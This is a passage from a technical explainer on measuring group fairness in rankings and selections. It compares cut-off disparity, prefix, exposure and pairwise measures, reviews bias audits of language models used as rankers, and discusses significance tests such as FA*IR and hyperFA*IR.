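The disparity shrinks to zero as k approaches N, because it equals the gap between the selected and unselected groups multiplied by 1 − s. A school that admits all its applicants has parity however it ranks them. In the worst possible ranking, where all 300 low-income applicants are at the bottom, the disparity is −0.30 for any number of places up to 700, but −0.078 with 900 places and −0.037 with 950.

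The shape of the score distributions matters too. Suppose two groups of equal size take a test, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. The curves overlap so much that a random member of the lower group outscores a random member of the other 44% of the time. But among the very highest scores, the small difference in averages produces a large difference in the number of people from each group.

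| Share of the pool selected | Lower group's share of places | Disparity | Selected–unselected gap | Difference in selection rates (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.9% | −0.131 | −0.132 | −0.5 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 39.8% | −0.102 | −0.107 | −2.0 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 41.3% | −0.087 | −0.097 | −3.5 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 43.7% | −0.063 | −0.084 | −6.3 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 46.0% | −0.040 | −0.080 | −8.0 | 0.85 |
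| 90% | 49.0% | −0.010 | −0.097 | −3.5 | 0.96 |

An employer who hired the top 5% on this test would fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and one who hired the top half would pass. The ratio of selection rates reaches 0.8 when about a third of the pool is hired. New York's audits, which use the median score as the cut-off for tools that only give scores, would report 0.85 however few people the employer interviewed.

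As places become scarcer, the disparity and the impact ratio get worse, but below the median the difference in selection rates shrinks because both rates fall towards zero. The selected–unselected gap is smallest at the median and grows in both directions. A college could therefore quote the difference in rates to make its most selective programme look fair, while a critic could quote the impact ratio to argue that it is not.

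With a different pair of bell curves, the gap can even change sign as the cut-off moves, so which group the test disadvantages depends on how many people it selects. Suppose the lower group's scores are also 20% more spread out. With a cut-off at the median, that group is still behind, with an impact ratio of 0.86. If the top 16% are selected, the two groups are exactly at parity. If only the top 5% are selected, the lower group gets 56% of the places, and the other group's impact ratio is 0.78, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

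Coarse scores make the disparity change more abruptly with k. The COMPAS risk scores have only ten values, so thousands of defendants are tied. Gale and Marian found that the racial disparity changed sharply each time the cut-off moved to include another score.

Schools in New York often do not know k when they rank their applicants. Gale and Marian tested how this affects their method, which adds bonus points to disadvantaged students' scores. Points calculated for a known k nearly removed the disparity at that k. Points calculated for a selection fraction of 5% worked well near 5% and worse further away. Points calculated for an average over all cut-offs in the top half of the list gave a lower disparity than the 5% points at most cut-offs, but a higher one at 5%. The bonus for economic need was 12 points in the 5% calculation and 18.5 in the averaged one, while the other three bonuses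 differed by a point or less.

### Order above the cut-off

Suppose a protected group is half the pool and has five of the ten places on a list. The disparity is zero whether its members are at ranks 1–5 or ranks 6–10. If the list is a page of search results, though, the order matters because items near the top get more attention. Researchers on search engines commonly assume that an item's attention is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for the first item, 0.63 for the second and 0.29 for the tenth. Under that assumption, ranks 1–5 get 2.95 units of attention in total and ranks 6–10 get 1.60.

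The logarithm is a convention, and a steeper curve would give a larger difference. If attention equals 1/rank, for example, the totals are 2.28 and 0.65.

Most lists fall between these extremes and are harder to judge. Yang and Stoyanovich give an example of ten people ranked by income, with women at ranks 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10. The disparity for women is +0.50 if only the top person gets the benefit, −0.25 if the top four do, −0.10 if the top five do and −0.21 if the top seven do. Summarizing the whole list in a single figure requires weighing the woman at the top against the three at the bottom, and measures differ in how they do this.

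### Averaging over many cut-offs

A *prefix measure* does not depend on a single k. It averages the parity gaps in the top 10, the top 20, the top 30 and so on, with more weight on the smaller cut-offs. Yang and Stoyanovich proposed three such measures in 2016, each ranging from 0 (parity) to 1 (the worst possible list).

Let qᵢ be the protected group's share of the top i items. The *normalised discounted difference*, rND, adds up the sizes of the disparities:

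rND = (1/Z) · Σ |qᵢ − p| / log₂ i, for i = 10, 20, 30, …, N

Z is the largest value that the sum can take for a list of that length and a group of that size. The *normalised discounted KL-divergence*, rKL, has the same weights but replaces |qᵢ − p| with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the make-up of the top i and that of the pool. The *normalised discounted ratio*, rRD, compares the number of protected items per unprotected item:

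rRD = (1/Z) · Σ |qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ) − p/(1 − p)| / log₂ i

In the running example, the cut-off at 100 would contribute gaps of 0.10 to rND, 0.026 to rKL and 0.18 to rRD, each divided by log₂ 100 (6.64) before normalisation.

Yang and Stoyanovich set any fraction in rRD to zero if its numerator or denominator is zero. If the first ten people on a list all belong to the protected group, the fraction 10/0 becomes 0, the same value as if none of them did. They accept that the results are not meaningful when the protected group is preferred or is a majority, and they use rRD only for disadvantaged minorities.

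The logarithmic weights in rND favour early cut-offs less than they appear to. The top 10 counts twice as much as the top 100 and three times as much as the top 1,000. But with a cut-off at every tenth rank, a list of 1,000 has 90 cut-offs beyond the top 100, and together they have about 84% of the weight. The choice of cut-offs therefore matters as much as the logarithm. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* uses only four, at 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, which gives the first two 61% of the weight, so its rND values are not comparable with those calculated at every tenth rank.

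Cut-offs ten ranks apart also miss the problem in the five-out-of-ten example. Exchanging the people at ranks 1–5 with those at ranks 6–10 does not change who is in the top 10 or above any later cut-off, so the rND is the same for both lists. Some researchers instead use every rank as a cut-off, which does detect the exchange.

The normaliser Z can give a middling score to a ranking that puts a whole minority last. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a pool of 1,000. If a ranking puts all its members at the bottom, the gap is 0.20 at each cut-off down to 800. If a ranking puts them all at the top, the gap is 0.80 at each of the first 20 cut-offs. The second ranking is the worst possible one by rND, so it sets Z, and the first scores only about 0.49. A score of 0.49 can therefore mean that the minority is completely excluded from the top 800 places, not halfway to exclusion.

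Yang and Stoyanovich's full results for the Florida defendants cover three rankings, each checked by race and by sex.

| Ranking by | Race: rND | Race: rKL | Sex: rND | Sex: rRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism score | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Violent recidivism score | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Prior arrests | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The columns for race differ mainly because of the squaring effect described earlier, but the columns for sex conflict. Ranking by prior arrests is the fairest of the three by rND, and ranking by violent recidivism is the fairest by rRD, though by small margins. The rKL for sex was between 0.01 and 0.02 on all three lists. Women were 19% of the defendants, so a list with every woman at the bottom would have an rND of roughly 0.5. The rND of 0.15 looks low but may be nearly a third of that. None of these numbers shows whether women are ranked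 too high or too low, because the formulas discard the sign.

Gale and Marian keep the sign. Their *log-discounted disparity* is a vector with one entry per attribute, and each entry is a weighted average of signed disparities:

(1/Z) · Σ (disparity at i) / log₂(i + 1), for i = 10, 20, 30, …, k

The sign of the disparity shows which group is behind, but opposite gaps at different cut-offs can cancel when they are combined. Suppose 20 of 40 applicants are women, and women hold seven of the first ten ranks, one of the next ten, two of the next ten and all of the last ten. The disparity is +0.20 at a cut-off of 10, −0.10 at 20 and −0.17 at 30. The log-discounted disparity over the whole list is 0.005, which looks like parity, while the rND is 0.39.

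Gale and Marian's objective does not have this flaw, because it sums the lengths of the disparity vectors, which are never negative. But their algorithm adjusts the bonus points in the direction opposite to the signed average, so it could stop at a list like the one above, where the average is zero and the objective is not. Bonus points usually move the gaps at all cut-offs in the same direction, so a large cancellation is probably uncommon, but it is easy to check for by plotting the disparity against k.

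### Exposure and pairwise parity

*Exposure* is the attention an item is assumed to receive because of its position. Singh and Joachims built parity measures on it in 2018, and *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual versions. A group's exposure is the average of 1/log₂(rank + 1) over its members, and a list has parity if the groups' exposures are equal. In the five-out-of-ten example, the group at ranks 1–5 has an exposure of 0.59 and the group at ranks 6–10 has 0.32. The gap can be expressed as a difference (−0.27 for the lower group) or a ratio (0.54).

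*Attention-weighted rank fairness* uses the same weights but compares each group's share of total attention with its share of the population. The group at ranks 1–5 gets 65% of the attention on the list but makes up 50% of the population.

*Pairwise parity* is the fraction of pairs of one protected and one unprotected item in which the protected item ranks higher, minus the fraction in which it ranks lower. It does not need an attention curve. The result is 1 if the whole protected group comes first, −1 if it comes last and 0 at parity. Ferrara and colleagues' check on income, described earlier, also counts pairs.

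Neither exposure nor pairwise parity depends on k, which is a drawback when only k places are available. Suppose the 300 low-income applicants in the running example filled ranks 351 to 650. Each would have 350 applicants from outside the group above them and 350 below, so pairwise parity would be perfect. But none would get one of the 100 places, and the disparity would be −0.30.

Exposure has a similar problem in long lists. With the logarithmic curve, the first 100 ranks in a list of 1,000 receive 17% of the total attention, and the other 83% goes to people who are not selected. With attention equal to 1/rank, the first 100 receive 69%.

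Gale and Marian compared the groups' exposures over the whole ranking in the New York data. The largest difference fell from 0.00899 to 0.00166 after they added bonus points, and they take this fivefold reduction as confirmation of their results on disparity. The check is reassuring, but most of the students it covers are far below any selective school's cut-off.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, combine exposure with a cut-off. Their *top-K exposure disparity* is the difference between two averages:

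(1/N_a) · Σ exposure of group a's items in the top K − (1/N_b) · Σ exposure of group b's items in the top K

N_a and N_b are the sizes of the whole groups, including items outside the top K, which contribute zero. If every selected item had the same exposure, the measure would equal the difference in selection rates times that exposure. The measure is therefore the difference in selection rates with extra weight on items near the top.

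Zhang and colleagues calculate exposure from scores instead of ranks. An item's exposure is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all items. This makes the measure easier to use in training a model, but exposure can change even when the order does not. For example, two items with scores of 1 and 0 receive 73% and 27% of the exposure, and doubling both scores changes the split to 88% and 12%.

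One set of experiments with film recommenders suggests that parity over the whole list is a poor substitute for parity at the top. The two groups were defined by whether a film was a horror film, a documentary or from before 1990, with one of these criteria used at a time. One version of the recommender was trained with a penalty on exposure differences over the entire list, and another with a penalty on differences in the top K. Both were tested at K = 50, 100 and 200. The version with the top-K penalty gave better recommendations at the same level of top-K disparity, particularly on the shorter lists.

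### Do the measures agree?

In Yang and Stoyanovich's list of ten incomes, the women at ranks 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 receive 2.29 units of logarithmic attention, and the men receive 2.25. By exposure, the list is almost at parity and slightly favours women. By the pairwise measure, it strongly favours men, with a score of −0.44, because women rank above men in only seven of the 25 pairs. The results differ because the woman at rank 1 makes up for the three at the bottom under the exposure measure but not under the pairwise one.

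Kuhlman and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that reducing one measure reduces the others. They proved that rND, rKL, rRD, exposure and the pairwise measure all reach their minimum at the same point, and that all of them except the pairwise measure must also improve or worsen together. In simulations, the pairwise measure did too.

The proof assumes that an advantaged group's chance of holding a given position never rises going down the list, and that a disadvantaged group's chance never falls. The theorem also concerns averages over many rankings produced in the same way. In a single list, each position either holds a woman or does not, so the assumption can hold exactly only if one group fills the top and the other the bottom. The income list breaks the assumption because women are at the top and then mostly at the bottom.

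To see how often real rankings satisfy the assumption, Kuhlman and colleagues used forecasts for fantasy football, a game in which players score points from real athletes' performances. Each week for the first 15 weeks of the 2019 season, about 90 experts ranked their top ten quarterbacks. Kuhlman and colleagues treated the league's two conferences as the groups and tested whether one conference's share rose or fell steadily with rank. Ten of the 15 weeks passed the test, and five failed even though nobody had any reason to discriminate. These counts are rough because the experts' lists resemble one another and so carry less information than 90 independent lists would. The assumption would probably fail more often at an institution that combines a ranking with reserved seats.

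The measures give scores of different sizes even when the assumption holds. In the simulations, a 20% minority placed entirely at the bottom scored only about 0.5 on rND, rKL and exposure, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but scored 1 on the pairwise measure. Kuhlman and colleagues therefore recommend the pairwise measure for reporting unfairness, especially towards a minority, and any of these four measures for reducing it. They advise against skew and rRD, which can grow without limit.

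The paper prints the formula for rKL with a minus sign between its two terms, where there should be a plus. With the minus, the divergence in the running example would be −0.188 instead of 0.026, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be negative. The derivative in the paper's appendix matches the version with a plus, so the error doesn't affect the proof.

Schumacher and colleagues tested 11 measures against 13 properties that a fairness measure might be expected to have. The measures were the three prefix measures, six exposure measures, attention-weighted rank fairness and pairwise parity. Four of the exposure measures also account for each item's relevance.

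For anyone who wants to rank schools or employers by fairness, the most important results are those on comparing lists. Schumacher and colleagues took lists of 20 to 500 items, 30% of them protected, and calculated each measure with the protected group ranked first and then last. A measure that is comparable across lengths would give the same two extreme values for every list, and only pairwise parity did. The difference in exposure, for example, is −0.16 when the protected group is last in a list of 20 and −0.04 when it is last in a list of 500. The longer list looks four times fairer, although both orders are as unfavourable to the group as possible. Gale and Marian likewise warn that exposure shrinks as a dataset grows.

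The same happened when the researchers fixed the length at 100 and varied the protected group's share from 10% to 90%. Again, only pairwise parity kept the same extreme values. On almost all the other measures, including rND and rKL, a list that put a minority last scored closer to parity than one that put the majority last. An auditor comparing two firms, one where 10% of applicants were disabled and one where 40% were, could mistake the difference in group size for a difference in treatment.

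The prefix measures and attention-weighted rank fairness had only one of the full list of 13 properties, fixed limits. That result is too harsh, because one of the properties requires the score to improve whenever a protected item moves above an equally relevant unprotected one. A measure of distance from parity should not have this property, since moving another protected item up when the protected group is already over-represented takes the list further from parity. Schumacher and colleagues themselves say that a measure need not have every property to suit a given use.

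Pairwise parity failed one property that applied to it, because swapping two neighbours at the bottom of the list changes it as much as swapping two at the top. It also requires the whole pool in ranked order, so an auditor cannot use it on a list of search results drawn from a much larger collection. For such lists, Schumacher and colleagues found exposure measures more suitable. The exposure measures all gave a lower score when an unprotected item was added to the end of the list, which the prefix measures did not always do.

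Gale and Marian's disparity was not among the 11, but some of the tests are easy to apply to it. Its sign shows which group is behind, and its limits do not depend on the length of the list as long as the selection fraction is small and constant. It fails the test on group size because its limits are −p and 1 − p, and it fails every test of order within the selection.

Raj and Ekstrand's empirical comparison, as Schumacher and colleagues summarise it, found no clear consensus among measures across datasets. This need not contradict Kuhlman and colleagues' theorem, which covers steady advantages averaged over many lists, because real data do not fully meet either condition. For a selection with a fixed number of equal places, the disparity at the actual k is the most direct measure. Plotting the disparity over the range of plausible cut-offs is more informative than an rND and needs no data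 beyond those used to calculate the rND.

### Audits of language models as rankers

Researchers now test the fairness of language models by having them rank job applicants, search results and hypothetical patients. These audits seldom compare prefix, exposure and pairwise measures together, so they cannot settle how well the three agree. Several do compare two ways of scoring a list, and the two scores tend to agree on which group is ahead but disagree on the size of the gap.

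*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) gives the clearest example of how results for the top of a list can differ from results for the whole list. It tested embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that software can match candidates to jobs, on pairs of profiles that differed only in gendered wording. In English and Dutch, the same people stayed in the top ten and the average candidate moved by less than one place. In French, one model moved candidates by as much as 525 places on average, almost always in the same direction, but most of that movement was far below the ranks a recruiter would read. An audit of the whole French list would therefore find severe bias, while an audit of only the top ten might find much less.

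Rankings can also be unstable without consistently favouring one gender. A larger model moved candidates by 113 to 121 places in languages with grammatical gender, but its directional bias score was at most 0.12 in absolute value, compared with 0.99 for the French result. A measure of group parity could miss this instability, which matters to individual applicants.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) had models rank transplant candidates and scored the lists with Borda points, which depend on a candidate's position. Without information about medical viability, every model moved Asian and female candidates up. Adding a logarithmic discount to give the top ranks more weight showed a similar preference, but it enlarged differences near the top and compressed those lower down, where most of the shifts for Hispanic candidates occurred.

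For search, *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) measured attention-weighted rank fairness after language models reordered the first results from a conventional search. The groups' exposure near the top stayed about the same, even when the models reordered 500 documents, and the conclusion held at a cut-off of 20. When documents were equally relevant, two models that compare many documents at once produced lists further from parity than the initial ranking. The finding about exposure appears stable across cut-offs, but the evidence comes from one measure.

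Other audits vary how they obtain the ranking. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) gave models anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers and asked them either to compare candidates directly or to score them and draw up a shortlist. Chinese men ranked highest under both methods, with an average rank of 1.32 in the direct comparison and 2.25 in the shortlist. Indian candidates ranked lowest in the direct comparison, and Malay women ranked lowest in the shortlist.

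*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that Arabic-sounding and feminine-sounding names had more weight when a model ranked candidates than when it scored them one by one. Its explanation is that names may matter little to a score in isolation but can separate otherwise similar candidates. If that is right, a tool could pass an audit of its scores but fail an audit of its rankings.

The pattern may not be general. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested a published finding that models favour minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them singly and penalise some of them when ranking them side by side. They looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the ranking tests, only the hiring data were precise enough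 to rule out an effect as large as the published one. The advantage of being listed first in the model's input was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

*Beyond the Name* (2026) shows how far such artefacts can distort the impact ratio. When its auditors made models choose between two résumés, the impact ratio for ethnic minorities against an Anglo comparator was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. The models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first. When the auditors allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent adverse impact disappeared.

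## Telling a gap from chance

If the school drew its 100 students by lottery, it would rarely admit exactly 30 from low-income families, so a gap would usually appear even though selection had nothing to do with income. A disparity of −0.10 therefore means little unless we know how often a lottery would produce one at least that large.

### The lottery as a yardstick

A draw from a fixed pool, in which nobody can win twice, follows the *hypergeometric distribution*. The chance that exactly x of the school's 100 places go to low-income applicants is

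C(300, x) · C(700, 100 − x) / C(1,000, 100)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. The top line counts the possible intakes with x low-income students, and the bottom line counts all possible intakes. The average is k·p = 30, and the standard deviation is

√(k · p(1 − p) · (N − k)/(N − 1)) = √(100 × 0.21 × 900/999) = 4.35

Adding up the chances for every x from 0 to 20 gives 0.012, so about one lottery in 80 would leave low-income applicants with 20 places or fewer. This is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if selection ignored income, not the probability that the school's ranking ignores income. A bell curve with the same average and spread gives 0.014.

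| Case | Places for the group | Lottery average | Disparity | Impact ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The school, 100 places | 20 | 30 | −0.10 | 0.58 | 0.012 |
| The same pool, 10 places | 2 | 3 | −0.10 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Very large pool, 10,000 places | 2,900 | 3,000 | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| 20 wheelchair users, 100 places | 0 | 2 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |

With ten places, the same disparity of −0.10 is one missing student, and more than a third of lotteries would leave the group at least that far short. With 10,000 places, a disparity of −0.01 is almost as hard to explain by chance as the school's, because the typical lottery gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of places. Chance can't plausibly explain the New York figures. If the top 5% is about 4,000 students, the low-income disparity of −0.252 is about 36 standard deviations from zero.

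The wheelchair users show the opposite limit. The school rejected all 20 of them, the worst possible result, and the gap is still not significant at the usual 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, the smallest share of bad outcomes that could count as evidence. At a school that admits a tenth of 1,000 applicants, a group needs at least 29 members before rejecting all of them is significant at the 5% level. Data from more years would help. If the school rejected all 20 wheelchair users who applied in each of three years, the p-value for the 60 rejections would be about 0.002.

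### Significance and size

A p-value depends on both the size of a gap and the amount of data, so a verdict based on it alone can pass a large gap and fail a small one. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) presents a web tool that summarises a ranking. Its fairness panel runs three statistical tests and prints "fair" or "unfair" for each, based on the p-value. At the 5% level, such a rule would pass the ten-place list, with an impact ratio of 0.58, and fail the 10,000-place one, with a ratio of 0.95. Printing the size of the gap beside the verdict would fix most of this problem.

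Another repair is to test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance, instead of whether it differs from zero. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) do this in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, declaring a violation only if the lower confidence bound for the gap is above the tolerance. A bound between zero and the tolerance is evidence of a gap but not of an unacceptable one. Suppose the school tolerates a shortfall of five places. A process with exactly that shortfall would admit 25 low-income students on average, but would still admit 20 or fewer about one time in seven. So although there is good evidence that the school's ranking is related to income, the evidence that its underlying shortfall exceeds five places is weak.

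Tang and colleagues also offer a stricter test for certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the worse error, and more sensitive tests for early screening, where missing a problem is worse. An auditor who checks many groups needs a further correction. Three yes/no attributes produce 26 subgroups besides the whole pool, and at the 5% level about one of them could look significant by chance.

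Failing to find a gap doesn't show that there is none. To show that two search systems were equally fair, *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* used two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below −0.05 and the other to rule out a difference above +0.05. Applied to disparity, this procedure would find the 10,000-place selection equivalent to parity, since its 90% confidence interval runs only from about −0.017 to −0.003. That selection is therefore significantly different from parity but close enough to it for most purposes. For the ten-place list, the tests would establish neither a significant difference from parity nor equivalence to it.

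Verdicts near a threshold can also change with a model's numerical settings. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different settings and compared pass–fail verdicts at a threshold of 0.05. In one set of comparisons, 6 of the 17 verdicts whose confidence intervals included the threshold changed, and none of the other 43 did. An interval can identify which verdicts to distrust, but it does not settle what to do next. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) objects that most audits stop there, with no rule for choosing between fixing the system, monitoring it, collecting more data and leaving it alone.

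### Why random rankings score above zero

The average disparity over many lotteries is zero, because overshoots and shortfalls cancel. An unsigned measure turns both into positive numbers, so its average is above zero. For the school's pool, the average size of a lottery's disparity is 0.035 with 100 places and 0.11 with ten. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also unsigned, and it averages about 0.05 for a ten-place lottery. A fair draw for ten places therefore tends to look worse than the school's actual list of 100, which has a disparity of size 0.10 and a divergence of 0.026.

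Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, analyse this error for gaps in a model's accuracy between groups, but the same mathematics applies here. The error is largest when some groups are small, and it can make an organisation with many small categories look more biased than one with a few large ones. For a squared measure, the expected excess equals the sampling variance, so the correction is to subtract that variance. The school's squared disparity is 0.010. A lottery would account for about 0.002 of that, leaving roughly 0.008, whose square root gives a corrected gap of 0.09.

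Bootstrapping, a common way to get a confidence interval by resampling the data, makes the problem worse because each resample adds its own noise. Lum and colleagues therefore correct for noise twice, once for the original sample and once for the resampling. On a standard US income dataset, they found significant differences between groups with the usual measures but not with the corrected one.

Averages over many cut-offs have the same bias, and the earliest cut-offs contribute most of it. The whole-list measure that Geyik and colleagues developed at LinkedIn is a weighted average of divergences at every rank. It is zero only if each group has its desired share at every rank, which is impossible at rank 1 because one group holds the only place. With a 30% protected group, the divergence there is at least 0.36 nats, and rank 1 has the largest weight, so short lists score badly. Schumacher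 and colleagues also found extreme-case differences between lists of different lengths. An auditor comparing a shortlist of 20 with one of 500 should shuffle each pool a few thousand times, compute the measure on every shuffle, and report how far the real list lies from the shuffled ones.

A smaller distortion arises because a group can fill only a whole number of places. With seven places, a group that makes up 30% of the candidates can get 29% or 43% of the places, but not 30%. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) describes similar jumps in accuracy and other classification metrics as the sample grows, and cautions that they also occur in measures such as the impact ratio.

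### FA\*IR: a test at every rank

FA\*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) also checks the order within the selection, by testing every prefix of the list from the top 1 to the top k. It starts from a target share p, which may come from the pool, a law or a voluntary commitment, and compares each prefix with a series of weighted coin tosses, where each toss produces a protected candidate with probability p. The list fails if any prefix contains so few protected candidates that the tosses would produce that number or fewer with probability α or less.

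Because the counts depend only on i, p and α, anyone can work them out beforehand. For α = 0.1 and no further correction, the protected candidates must appear by these ranks:

| Target share | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| 40% | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

Zehlike and colleagues try this on the German job site XING, with a target of 40% women. A search for economists returned one woman at the top followed by nine men. The list fails at rank 9, where the test requires a second woman. A search for copywriters returned its first woman at rank 7, so that list fails at rank 5, where the test requires one.

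Testing many prefixes raises the risk of rejecting a fair list. For example, when the target is 50% and each of 12 ranks is filled by tossing a fair coin, 6.3% of lists fail at rank 4 because they have no protected candidate in the first four ranks. Another 3.1% first fail at rank 7, 3.5% at rank 9, and 1.7% at rank 12. In total, 14.6% of these lists fail, although each test has an error rate of at most 10%.

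The FA\*IR correction automates this sum. It steps through the ranks where the minimum rises, tracking the probability of each count among the lists that have passed so far. It then searches for the stricter threshold for the individual tests that brings the total back to 10%. For a 30% target, this threshold is 0.022 with 100 places and 0.0103 with 1,000. Treating the 100 tests as independent would give about 0.001, which is much too strict because a list short of protected candidates in its top 50 is probably also short in its top 51.

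The corrected test can pass a ranking with a large gap. In the running example, the correction lowers the minimum at rank 100 from 24 low-income students to 21, so the school fails by one. With 21 it could pass, provided it also met the minimums at earlier ranks, although its disparity would be −0.09 and its impact ratio 0.62, far below four-fifths. Passing FA\*IR means only that the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance.

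An algorithm can use the same table to re-rank candidates. It keeps protected and other candidates in two queues, each sorted by score, and takes the best candidate available unless the table requires a protected one. Zehlike and colleagues applied it to Florida defendants, ranked from least to most likely to reoffend, with a target of 50% for Black defendants, who were 51% of the pool. Their share of the top 1,000 rose from 25% to 46%, short of the target because the table's minimum counts allow for chance. By the researchers' measure, the defendant whom the re-ranking treated worst dropped 319 places.

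### hyperFA\*IR: a pool that runs out

Coin tosses are a poor model when the selection takes much of the pool, because each pick changes the makeup of the people left. If the school has filled 99 places and admitted 20 low-income applicants, 280 of the 901 people left are low-income, so the next lottery draw picks one with probability 0.311 instead of 0.30. *hyperFA*IR* replaces the coin tosses with draws of this kind, which is the hypergeometric model again. For the school, this lowers the probability modestly, from 0.016 to 0.012, because it admits only a tenth of its pool.

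The choice of model matters more in the earlier case of 900 places for the same 1,000 applicants, with 250 places going to low-income students. The probability of a count that low is about 0.08 under the coin model and below one in 100,000 under the hypergeometric model. The hypergeometric result is easier to understand from the rejections, since 50 of the 100 rejected applicants were low-income and a lottery would have rejected 30 on average. Testing the top k for a shortage is equivalent to testing the remaining N − k for an excess, but the coin model gives different probabilities for the two tests.

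The finite pool makes the FA\*IR correction impractical to calculate directly, so *hyperFA\*IR* simulates it. It shuffles the pool many times and records the smallest p-value across all ranks of each shuffle. The 10th percentile of these smallest values becomes the threshold for each individual test. A real list can also be scored by the fraction of shuffles whose smallest p-value is no larger than its own. About 1.5 million shuffles are enough to estimate the probabilities to within 0.001, with 90% confidence.

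The paper applies this to three cohorts at an elite university, with students ranked by their grades and a significance level of 10%.

- In a cohort of 56, students from poorer backgrounds were 58% of the list but under-represented in most of its upper part. The score was 4.11%, which counts as unfair, and the coin model agreed less strongly.
- In another cohort, poorer students made up 32% of the list and were spread evenly through it. Both models gave scores above 70%.
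- In the last cohort women were over-represented, and every woman appeared in roughly the top 70% of the ranking, so the bottom contained only men. The score was 1.68%. The coin model found nothing wrong.

The women's result is the best argument for the new model, because a method designed for the top of a list had missed the men at the bottom. The result for the 56 students is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose a one-sided test after noting that poorer students were under-represented, and a two-sided test would roughly double the score to 8%. That is still under 10%, but one score that low among three cohorts is not very surprising.

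In an unweighted lottery, a group's expected share of the selection equals its share of the pool, whereas FA\*IR accepts any target share. *hyperFA\*IR* therefore adds a weighted version in which protected candidates' tickets count more. If the group is 30% of the pool, a weight of 2.33 gives it a starting share of 50%. Its expected share then falls back towards 30% as the list gets longer, so the group does not run out early.

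### Search results that depend on the query

A search engine's results can have the same mix as the catalogue overall and still vary with what the user searched for. Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendation or Discrimination?*, test for this with *distribution parity*, which requires the top K results to have the same mix as the catalogue whatever the value of the protected attribute in the query.

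Their example is a visual search tool that takes a photograph of a garment on a fashion model and returns the six most similar images. The tool might match the person instead of the garment. They used software to sort the models into six skin tones, then made a table of how often each tone was returned for queries of each tone, with an added row for the catalogue. A chi-square test covers all the tones at once by measuring how far the counts are from those expected if the table's rows and columns were unrelated. Follow-up tests then cover one tone each.

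On the full catalogue of 51,740 images, queries for every skin tone returned too many images of the same tone. The *risk ratio*, a tone's share of the results divided by its share of the catalogue, was 8.41 for the darkest tone. For the most common tone it was 1.10, which is within the range the four-fifths rule allows but was still highly significant. On a smaller catalogue of 1,812 dresses, the second-darkest tone had a ratio of 2.01, but with only 30 query images the confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 4.19 and the result was not significant. Only two dresses had a model with the darkest skin tone. In simulations, 400 to 600 catalogue images were enough for the combined test to detect a ratio of 0.8 in 80% of runs, but rare tones needed more. Khaziev and colleagues conclude that their test is least likely to detect bias against the most marginalised models.

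The chi-square test probably overstates the evidence from the full catalogue because it treats all the images as independent. The catalogue contains several views of the same garment on the same person, so a query may retrieve other shots from its own session. The dresses catalogue is the cleaner check because it has only front views, and its ratios for the better-represented tones are similar or slightly lower.

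### Does a complete pool need a test?

Statisticians usually test hypotheses because they have seen only a sample. The school has records for all 1,000 applicants, so its disparity is exactly −0.10, whatever the p-value. On this view, significance tests do not apply here.

The usual reply is that the test concerns the process that made the list. *hyperFA\*IR* treats a ranking as the outcome of a process, and a fair process can still produce a list that departs from parity. This matters for conclusions that go beyond this year's intake, such as whether to change the formula, whether next year will look the same, or whether a firm that interviewed ten people tends to reject women. Some processes use random numbers, as New York's screened programmes do, and a gap that arises there could be due to chance.

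Everyone already knows that a school that ranks applicants by marks isn't choosing them by lottery. Marks are related to income, so with enough applicants the test will almost always reject the lottery, which adds no new information. The p-value is most useful for small selections, where it guards against reading a pattern into two or three people. A claim about who got the places can rest on the disparity without a test.

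### Missing and wrong group labels

Every calculation so far assumes that the labels are complete and correct. Suppose 60 of the 280 rejected low-income applicants left the income question blank, everyone else answered it, and the auditor dropped the blanks. The group's share of the pool would fall from 30% to 25.5%, the disparity from −0.10 to −0.055, and the p-value would rise to 0.11, even though the ranking and the intake had not changed. Losing records at random causes less systematic error but still reduces precision. When *Access Denied* (2025) cut the sample in its simulated audits by 70%, the proportion of parity figures that stayed within the original confidence interval fell from 100% to 68%.

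Often nobody asked the question in the first place, and auditors infer race or sex from names, addresses or photographs. If a classifier correctly labels a fraction t of the group and wrongly labels a fraction f of everyone else, then

measured share = f + (t − f) × true share

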